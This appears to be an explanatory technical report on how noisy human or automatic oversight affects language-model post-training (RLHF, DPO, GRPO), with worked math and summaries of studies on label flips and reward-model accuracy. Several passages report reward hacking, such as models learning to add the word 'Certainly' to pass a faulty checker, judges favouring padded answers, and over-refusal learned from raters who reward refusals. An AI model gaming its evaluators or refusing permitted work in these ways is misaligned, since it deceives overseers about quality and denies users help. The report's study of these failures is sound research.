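# Does noisy oversight make AI models more conservative, or only wrong in a different way?

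## What do "noisy oversight" and "conservative" mean?

Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in two broad phases. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model using judgments about its own outputs. These judgments come from people, other AI models, and automatic checkers such as software tests. The oversight signal consists of the labels, comparisons or scores that these evaluators give and that developers train the model on. Oversight is noisy to the extent that the evaluators make mistakes.

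Researchers call the model in training a policy, because it assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible responses. A stage of post-training changes a starting policy into a new one. Mistakes in the oversight signal could weaken the training, leaving the model closer to its starting policy than accurate oversight would. They could also train the model towards something its developers never wanted.

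### From a comparison label to an updated policy

The best-known form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this approach, used about 10,000 examples for the instruction step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

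Suppose a user asks a language model how to sleep better. The model writes answer A, which suggests regular hours and less coffee, and answer B, which suggests a sleeping pill every night. A rater reads both and marks A as better, and that mark is the comparison label.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. It gives A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between them into a probability:

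P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 73%, and a gap of 3 into 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. The size of the correction equals the probability the reward model had assigned to the opposite label. If A already leads B by 1, a label favoring A makes a correction of 0.27, while a mistaken label favoring B makes a correction of 0.73 the other way, so a single reversed label can outweigh more than one correct label.

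The rater's part ends there. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The label affects the language model only through these scores, including scores for responses that no rater has read.

Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, developers usually add a cost for moving away from the starting policy. The policy π then maximizes

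average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that π produces, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), for a prompt x and a response y. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when π favors responses that the starting policy would rarely give. The strength of this KL penalty is β, and a larger β keeps the model nearer its start. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

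π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward and on β. Suppose the starting policy finds A and B equally likely and the reward gap is only 0.1. With β = 1, the optimal policy picks A over B about 52% of the time. With β = 0.02, it picks A more than 99% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. Errors that look minor in the reward model can become large once a weakly restrained policy optimizes against it. The paper's β is the inverse of the one here.

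Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparison labels, again with a β that ties it to the starting policy. Developers also now chain many training stages together. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which they train several specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, then merge the specialists' skills into one final model. The starting policy for one stage is often the product of another, so how safe it is to stay close to that policy depends on how good the earlier training was.

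### From a pass/fail verdict to an update

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a checker that compares an answer with a key or runs a program against tests. The usual name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a single round into four operations:

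1. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt.
2. The checker gives each response a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage: (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

If two of eight attempts at a programming task are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the checker also passes one wrong program by mistake, the mean rises to 0.375 and all three accepted programs get +1.29. Training then strongly encourages that wrong program instead of mildly discouraging it. The two correct programs lose about a quarter of their advantage, and the five remaining failures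 get −0.77. When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

The original GRPO includes a KL penalty, which Shao and colleagues put directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, but that limit is relative to the policy of a few steps earlier, which itself keeps moving. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes a version of GRPO without the penalty, intended to let the model explore more freely. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective pulls the model back towards its starting policy. If noise keeps the model close to that policy, it does so by making the updates weaker or less consistent.

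### Random and systematic errors

The rest of this report relies on the distinction between random and systematic checker errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is actually good or bad, so the rates at which the checker passes bad answers and fails good ones stay constant throughout training. The chance of a systematic error also depends on other features of the prompt and response. Its rate can change during training because the model may learn to produce or avoid the responses that trigger it.

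A teacher who accidentally mismarks one quiz answer in twenty, no matter who wrote it, makes random errors that students can't do anything about. A teacher who gives higher marks to longer essays makes systematic errors, and students who notice will write longer essays.

AI evaluators have habits like the second teacher's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested three AI judges on 23 answers that contained a numbered list, each padded with a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment illustrates the definition, because padding is a property of the response and a model can learn to add it. The judges also tended to favor whichever of two similar answers came first. A model can't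 control where its answer appears, so a developer can deal with this by shuffling the order.

An exploitable false positive is a systematic error that rewards a bad response and that the model can learn to trigger. Systematic errors can also penalize good responses, as when a checker rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar format.

For comparison labels, the simplest random error reverses each label with the same probability, called the flip rate ε. These reversals are in addition to the inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, in which raters often split on close pairs and rarely on lopsided ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that real mistakes typically cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. Such mistakes don't meet the strict definition of random error, even when they favor no particular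 kind of response.

### Four meanings of "conservative"

People who say that noise makes a model more conservative may have any of these in mind:

- The model stays near its starting policy, which the KL divergence measures.
- The reward model becomes less confident, so that its predicted probabilities move towards 50%.
- The model exploits its evaluator less, and collects fewer high scores that it does not deserve.
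- The model hedges or refuses more often.

Here, "conservative" mainly means staying near the starting policy. None of the four senses of the word guarantees any of the others.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that reversing a share of the labels made a reward model less confident, moving its probabilities towards 50%, but reduced its accuracy much less. The policy's behaviour also depends on β. A small β can turn a narrow reward gap into a near-certain choice, as in the example above, while a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point however confident the reward model is.

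A model can stay close to its starting policy and still exploit a faulty checker. One of the checkers that Egashira and colleagues built accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and a model can add that word to its answers without changing much else. Conversely, a model trained with an accurate checker might move far from its starting policy without exploiting anything.

Refusal is perhaps the most misleading of the four, because "conservative" suggests it in ordinary speech. A starting policy that answers most requests has to change a good deal before it refuses many of them. Lambert discusses over-refusal in the chapter on overoptimization, which is training that keeps raising the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls. If raters reward refusals too generously, a model can exploit that error by refusing more often.

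### How much of the data is wrong?

Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of raters did so 77.3% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters compared summaries of online posts, and their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Agreement also depends on what raters are judging. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which response is more helpful and 86% on which is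 less harmful.

Published noise rates are often higher than these figures justify. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) write that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy, and 19–37% for crowd workers. They credit the crowd-worker range to Zheng and colleagues, whose tables report how often human raters agreed (81% excluding ties, 63% including them) but no such error rate. The range very probably comes from subtracting these agreement rates from 100%. The raters were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues treat as experts, rather than crowd workers.

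Even if every disagreement came from a mistake, subtracting the agreement rate from 100% would overstate the error rate. If two raters each err independently with probability e, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 81% then implies that each rater errs about 11% of the time, not 19%. Agreement of 73% implies about 16%.

Many disagreements between raters are not mistakes. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that there is often no clear right answer when outputs are similar, so raters who understand the task the same way and try to be consistent still disagree. Halpern and colleagues argue that standard methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy views of a single truth, when people may simply want different things. If 60% of people prefer a brief answer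 and 40% a thorough one, their labels look the same as those from a population in which everyone prefers brief answers but chooses wrongly 40% of the time. High agreement can also mislead, because raters who share a bias towards long answers will agree even when they are wrong.

Automatic estimates do not resolve the matter. Pan and colleagues ran an error-detection tool, Cleanlab, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in the cleanest dataset and 47.8% in the noisiest, a collection of preferences from Reddit. It is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from careless labelling and how much from questions on which people disagree. A figure like "30% noise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was estimated, and it does not show whether the mistakes lean in the same direction.

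### Two rival answers

Rad and colleagues summarize the effect of noise as "rate, not fate". In their analysis of GRPO, random checker errors slow learning but don't change its end result, provided that the checker passes good answers more often than bad ones (that is, Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is above zero). This gives some support to the idea that noise makes a model conservative, but only temporarily. At any given step before training finishes, a model trained with a noisy checker has changed less than one trained with a perfect checker. With enough training and no KL penalty, it reaches the same result.

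The other answer is that noisy oversight makes a model wrong in a different way. Egashira and colleagues accept that random errors mostly cause delay, but argue that practical checkers also make systematic errors. In their experiments, systematic false positives could halt improvement early or destroy the model's ability to do the task, and the overall error rate at the start did not predict which would happen. Such a model may change as much as a well-supervised one, but in a direction determined by its evaluator's mistakes. The two groups agree about the effects of random errors but disagree about how well random errors describe the evaluators that developers actually use.

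## Why would random labelling mistakes keep a model near its starting point?

Random labelling mistakes make good and bad responses look more alike than they are, so a reward model trained on those labels gives them more similar scores. A KL penalty of fixed strength then keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

### How reversed labels shrink a reward difference

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 90 of them prefer A. Now reverse each label with probability 0.2. On average, 18 of the 90 votes for A become votes for B, and 2 of the 10 votes for B become votes for A, which leaves A with 74. In general, if raters prefer A with probability p and the flip rate is ε, the observed preference is

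p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

The factor is 1 − 2ε because each reversal takes a vote from one option and gives it to the other. The preference's distance from an even split is multiplied by this factor, here falling from 0.40 to 0.24. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses the same formula for yes-or-no classification, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes the same constant flip rate for comparisons between language model responses.

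A Bradley–Terry reward model stops changing when its predictions match the observed label frequencies, because the corrections from opposing labels then cancel out. With the original labels, the model settles at a 90% prediction for A, which is a reward difference of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With the flipped labels, it settles at 74%, or log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

Random mistakes shrink large differences by a greater proportion than small ones. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(Δ) ≈ 1/2 + Δ/4, so a small difference Δ becomes about (1 − 2ε)Δ. For a very large difference, p approaches 1 and p̃ approaches 1 − ε, so the learned difference levels off at log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.2, this limit is log 4, or about 1.39.

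| True reward difference | True preference | Observed preference (ε = 0.2) | Learned difference | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 53.0% | 0.12 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 74.0% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 4.0 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 1.32 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 99.97% | 80.0% | 1.39 | 17% |

The noise almost erases the distinction between a lead of 4 and a lead of 8.

Similar shrinkage appears in much simpler models. Zetterqvist, Jörnsten and Jonasson (2021), in *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularisation*, prove that logistic regression with a single input underestimates the slope when some labels are wrong, under mild conditions that constant-rate flips satisfy. The proof is for the limit of unlimited data, so more data does not fix this. For a classifier that compares the averages of two groups, *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel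 Mean* (2015) shows that flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the weights by exactly 1 − 2ε and leaves all the classifier's decisions unchanged.

The shrinkage occurs only when the reward model makes no allowance for random labelling mistakes. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work that trained agents on people's comparisons of short video clips, assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so the assumed flip rate is 5%. A reward model with this assumption treats some contradictory labels as mistakes, and it recovers the full reward difference if the assumed rate is right. Choosing the rate is harder. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the earlier work did not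 explain the 10% figure, and fits the rate to data instead.

Constant-rate flips are only one kind of random mistake. Raters might instead find all differences harder to see. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates this with a temperature T, so that the probability of preferring A becomes σ(Δ/T). Doubling T has the same effect as halving every reward difference Δ, so a pair that raters labelled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. This kind of noise puts no ceiling on how often raters agree, so a large enough difference still produces near-unanimous labels, and the labels still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

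### How a smaller reward difference restrains the policy

For two responses, the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty becomes

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

If noise with a flip rate of ε multiplies a small reward difference by 1 − 2ε, the effect is the same as leaving the reward alone and replacing β with the larger value β/(1 − 2ε). For example, a flip rate of 20% turns a β of 0.5 into an effective β of about 0.83.

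Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) express the same optimum in terms of preferences in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. For both RLHF and DPO, the final odds are the starting odds times (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). If β = 0.5 and the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the final odds are (p/(1 − p))^2.

- With accurate labels, the odds for A are 9² = 81 to 1, so the policy chooses A 98.8% of the time.
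- With 20% of labels reversed, they are about 2.85² = 8.1 to 1, so it chooses A 89.0% of the time.

The policy still prefers A, but its KL divergence from the starting policy falls from 0.63 to 0.35. The approximation is accurate only for small differences, and at 2.20 it understates how much the noise restrains the policy. The β with the same effect is 1.05, not the 0.83 that the approximation gives.

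The reward model ranks A above B in both cases, but the policy might not. Suppose the starting policy favored B by 20 to 1. Training on accurate labels would leave A ahead by about 4 to 1, while training on noisy labels would leave B ahead by about 2.5 to 1. A policy that stays near its starting point keeps its mistakes as well as its strengths, and Chen and colleagues found that starting policies often give the worse response in a pair the higher probability.

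The effect of noise on the policy also depends on β. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the odds for A are about 3.5 billion to 1 with accurate labels and 35,000 to 1 with noisy ones, so both policies choose A more than 99.99% of the time. Noise restrains the policy noticeably only when β is large enough, relative to the reward differences, that the KL penalty already restrains the policy somewhat with accurate labels.

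### What happens when labels always agree

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the opposite case, in which raters always prefer A to B. Then p = 1, and no finite reward difference makes the Bradley–Terry model predict exactly 100%, so training can always reduce the loss further by widening the gap. In the limit the difference is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty is still in the objective, but it no longer restrains the choice between the two answers.

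A constant flip rate ε limits the reward difference when there are many labels for the pair. At most a share 1 − ε of them can favor A, so the difference stays below log((1 − ε)/ε) and the penalty keeps some influence. With ε = 0.2 and β = 0.5, a policy that starts evenly split between A and B ends up choosing A 94% of the time, even if every labeller truly prefers A. In this respect, random mistakes keep a model closer to its starting point than perfect labels would.

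The protection is much weaker when each pair has few labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% because the sample is small. With that preference, three labels would all favor the better answer about half the time. Noise makes unanimity less common. If raters always agree but 20% of their labels are reversed, five labels will all match only about a third of the time. But a single label is always unanimous, so a reversed one looks like full support for the worse answer. According to Chen and colleagues, most preference datasets either use one rater per comparison or publish only the majority choice. Any softening must then come from the model treating similar pairs alike, so that correct labels on some pairs offset reversed labels on others.

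Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF suffers less from this problem than DPO, because reward models in practice don't fit the labels perfectly and so never reach the extreme scores. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks that protection. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds of a preference with the plain probability, which can't exceed 1. Suppose A always beats B, the two appear equally often in the comparisons, and the starting policy chooses each half the time. With β = 0.5, the ideal IPO policy chooses A only 73% of the time.

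Under IPO's ideal objective, random label flips have exactly the same effect as a larger β, because they multiply every difference between probabilities by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. For RLHF and DPO, this equivalence holds only approximately, when the differences are small.

### When the ranking survives

A stayed ahead of B in the worked example, and much older theory explains why random mistakes often leave the right answer recoverable. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) consider a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from records of past inspections, some of them wrong. Every record has the same probability of being wrong, which must be below one half. The official picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest records.

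Suppose 20% of the records are wrong. The correct rule then disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that misjudges one traveler in ten disagrees with 26%, because a rule disagrees with a record when exactly one of them is wrong. The correct rule still fits the records better, but its margin has shrunk from 10 points to 6, again by a factor of 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 50% the margin vanishes, and beyond that the opposite rule fits better.

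A smaller margin takes more examples to detect. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. A flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many examples as error-free labelling, and 40% requires 25 times as many. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive a matching result for a version of DPO that corrects for noise, where the bound on the policy's error grows as 1/(1 − 2ε).

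In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues allow the two kinds of mistake to have different rates. The margin is then multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two rates, which is Youden's J. Unequal rates can also move the decision threshold, which stays at 50% when the rates are equal. If 40% of good items carry a "bad" label and no bad items carry a "good" one, the best rule for predicting the noisy labels is to call an item good only when its true chance of being good exceeds 83%.

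An advantage of pairwise comparison labels is that unequal flip rates reduce to a single symmetric one, as *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves. If a rater errs 10% of the time when the better answer comes first and 30% when it comes second, and the developer shuffles the order, every pair has a flip rate of 20%.

Even so, a constant flip rate doesn't always preserve the ranking. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that it does if the model can give any score to any input. They also restate a 2010 result by Long and Servedio about linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. If a linear model trains with a standard loss such as logistic loss, any constant flip rate above zero can reduce it to guessing on some specially constructed datasets that it could otherwise separate perfectly. Strong penalties on large weights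 make most standard methods robust to these flips.

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response one score, so the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Flipped labels break this rule because they shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. With ε = 0.2, two differences of 2 shrink to 0.99 each and add up to 1.97, while the full difference of 4 shrinks to 1.32, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

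This can reverse a ranking even with unlimited data. Suppose response A's true score is 4 above C's, B's is 1.5 above D's, and D's is 1.5 above C's. B is then 3 above C, so A is better than B. If raters make only those three comparisons and 20% of the labels flip, the reward model learns that A leads C by only 1.32. It learns a lead of 0.80 for B over D and for D over C, so it puts B 1.61 above C and ranks B above A. If raters compared every pair equally often, the true order would survive. Random noise therefore preserves the order of a single pair, but preserves the ranking of a whole set of responses only under some conditions. It is unclear how often such reversals happen in real reward models.

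### How the theory fares with real language models

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) brings this theory closer to actual training by analyzing a family of methods, including DPO and IPO, after a limited number of training steps instead of at the optimum. The analysis assumes that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new examples stays near zero until the flip rate ε gets close to 50%, and with more data it stays there even closer to 50%. If the clusters overlap, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², times a factor that grows as the clusters spread out. Near a flip rate of 50%, the error rises roughly linearly towards 50%.

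They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on statements about particular behaviours, reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set of statements concerned a "desire to remove safety precautions", and the other concerned willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate. The clusters in the second set were more than three times as far apart, and accuracy on it began to decline steadily only at a higher flip rate. Separation depends on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the examples better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model did worse on both.

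These experiments support the claim that training can still shift a model toward the preferred responses when some labels are randomly flipped. They provide less evidence about how far the model shifts. Im and Li count a pair as correct if training raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other one, by any amount, compared with the starting policy. A model could therefore score nearly 100% with noisy labels and still have changed much less than it would have with clean ones.

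### What the derivation assumes

The calculation uses the same flip rate for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models rates that vary with the input, and a varying rate shrinks some reward differences more than others.

It also assumes unlimited data, so that the observed preference equals its expected value. With limited data, noise scatters the observed preferences as well as shrinking them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 comparisons in which Bradley–Terry noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. The scaling trend from the noiseless experiments persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the same trend only with more comparisons. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, so repeated passes over the data could not average out the mistakes.

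Exact optimization is a stronger assumption. Chen and colleagues calculated how often an ideally trained policy would give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, then measured several public models. The real models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the typical ideal figure, partly because DPO rarely reverses a ranking that the starting policy got wrong, even with good labels. A real model may therefore stay near its starting policy for reasons unrelated to noise. However, the shrinkage occurs even before training finishes. When the reward model still scores A and B equally, the average correction from a label is proportional to p̃ − 1/2, so noise multiplies it by exactly 1 − 2ε from the first step.

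The argument also depends on a KL penalty. Without one, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring response, whether it leads by 2.20 or by 1.05.

Even with a penalty, noise that shrinks reward differences keeps the policy nearer its start only if the policy update depends on the size of those differences. GRPO removes that dependence by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If noise multiplies every score in a group by 0.6, it also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.6, so the advantages are the same as they would be without noise. A developer who adjusts β until the policy reaches a chosen distance from its start would cancel the effect in much the same way.

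## What do noisy labels do to a reward model's accuracy and confidence?

If the theory is right, randomly reversed labels should pull a reward model's scores closer together but leave most of its rankings intact. Researchers test this by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of a dataset's preference pairs and training a reward model on the result. They check how often the model picks the better response in pairs whose labels they didn't swap.

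### Flipping 30% of the labels

Shen and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on four public datasets. HH-RLHF contains human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, UltraFeedback has labels from an AI model, LMSYS contains votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. They trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, they kept at least 88%.

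The share of peak accuracy overstates how well a reward model holds up, because guessing alone gets half the pairs right. If peak accuracy on a dataset is 68%, guessing keeps 74% of it. The worst of the 16 results, 79%, came from the Llama2-7B model trained on HH-RLHF. If that model's peak accuracy was also about 68%, a typical figure for this dataset, it ended at about 54%, little better than guessing. The best results are more reassuring, since a model that keeps 95% of a 72% peak still has more than four-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

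The reward models' confidence changed much more consistently. Shen and colleagues examined predictions on RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the better response would win clustered around 50% for every model and dataset. This happened fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and the researchers suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with. The effects of two rounds of random flips multiply. If 20% of the labels are already wrong at random and a researcher randomly flips 30%, small reward differences shrink to 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of their true size, the same as with a single flip rate of 38%.

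### Why accuracy misses the shrinkage

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response in each pair it scores higher. Dividing every score by ten therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, but a policy trained on the smaller scores with the same KL penalty would learn far less.

Flipped labels reduce accuracy only when they change which response scores higher. With unlimited data that rarely happens, but with limited data each learned difference contains some estimation error. If this error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a true reward difference of 1 is learned with the wrong sign about 2% of the time. A 20% flip rate shrinks the difference to 0.57, which raises that figure to 13% even if the estimation error does not grow. A true difference of 4 shrinks to 1.32, which almost never changes sign. Flipped labels therefore reduce accuracy mainly on close pairs, and a test made up of easy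 pairs will show little of the loss.

### Does noise improve calibration?

A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the choices it makes with 80% confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Shen and colleagues found that this error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped, for a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench.

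The improvement suggests that the original reward model was overconfident, not that a model learns more from worse labels. A model that is 95% confident in choices it gets right 77% of the time is overconfident by 18 points, and pulling its confidence towards 50% narrows that gap even if its accuracy falls slightly. A developer could get the same benefit without noise by dividing all the scores by a suitable constant, which doesn't reduce accuracy.

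Noise would harm a reward model that was already well calibrated. In the earlier example, a 20% flip rate lowered a correct prediction of 90% to 74%, which is 16 points too low. A model can also have a low calibration error without being able to tell better responses from worse ones. Shen and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the average label has a calibration error of zero. In their test, which presents every pair in both orders, such a model would predict 50% every time.

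### Larger losses in later experiments

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, found much larger losses on one dataset. They proposed a method in which two reward models filter each other's training data, and compared it with a standard reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B. The standard model's accuracy fell as follows:

| Training data | Test pairs | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
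|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.85% | 69.41% | 60.60% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out | 72.60% | 67.26% | 62.60% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.76% | 70.19% | 66.53% |
| HH-RLHF | Held-out | 68.05% | 66.47% | 59.99% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.53% | 65.78% | 64.42% |

Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated set of 80,000 preference pairs, produced a much better reward model than HH-RLHF did when its original labels were used. Flipping 40% of the labels made the Skywork-Reward model worse than the HH-RLHF one and removed more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

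Even with 40% of its training labels flipped, a standard reward model still disagreed with many of the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues picked out the 40% of training pairs that the model fitted worst. Flipped labels made up 78% of this group, compared with the 40% expected in a random selection.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, studied labels that also record how strong a preference is, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Their reward model learns where to draw the lines between the levels, so that "significantly better" corresponds to a larger reward difference than "slightly better". They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, which has under 9,000 training examples, and replaced some of the labels with levels chosen at random. The RewardBench results were:

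| Labels replaced | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

A random label is correct half the time, so replacing half the labels with random ones weakens the signal only about as much as flipping a quarter of them.

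Accuracy on safety held up well until more than half the labels were random, then dropped by 14 points. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal than others, and Shen and colleagues also found that safety accuracy changed little until 40% of labels were flipped. Accuracy on Chat Hard, where the better response is less obvious, declined from the start. Reasoning scores were erratic. A model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8%, higher than one trained with half its labels intact, so small differences within a single category mean little.

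Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a label one level up or down. Moving every label left the average at 84.6%, no worse than with the original labels. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases, but the experiment does not test that, because each label was equally likely to move up or down. The errors had no consistent direction. A one-level move also never reverses a preference, since a +1 can become 0 or +2 but not −1. The result shows that a reward model can learn well from labels that misjudge the strength of a preference but don't reverse it. It provides little evidence about raters who all err in the same direction.

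### Why the studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure and add noise. By Shen and colleagues' measure, the reward models in the 2025 experiments kept between 72% and 97% of their original accuracy at a 40% flip rate, which sounds less alarming than a 23-point fall. Raising the flip rate ε from 30% to 40% also halves the remaining signal, because 1 − 2ε drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

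The quality of the original labels also affects how much accuracy a reward model loses when labels are flipped. The error-detection tool that Pan and colleagues used flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF, 6% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model trained on poor labels starts with lower accuracy and so has less to lose, but this can't fully explain the difference between datasets. If existing and added errors are both random, their effects multiply, so noisy datasets should lose roughly the same proportion of their signal as clean ones. On RewardBench, however, the HH-RLHF model kept 87% of its advantage over guessing at a 40% flip rate, while the Skywork model kept 31%.

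HH-RLHF also has about twice as many pairs as Skywork-Reward, so random mistakes have more chance to cancel out. At a 40% flip rate, its 161,000 labels are equivalent to roughly 6,400 clean ones, and Skywork's 80,000 to 3,200. But the HelpSteer2 model did well with the equivalent of only about 2,200 clean labels, averaging 75.7% with half its labels replaced.

Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, and earlier training may matter more. Among the base models that Shen and colleagues tested, the largest, Llama2-7B, lost the most accuracy on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Its chat version, however, kept more than 90% of its peak accuracy on all four datasets. The chat version had already gone through instruction and preference training, some of it on HH-RLHF. Im and Li likewise found that an instruction-tuned model tolerated more noise than its base version, and the HelpSteer2 experiments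 also started from an instruction-tuned model.

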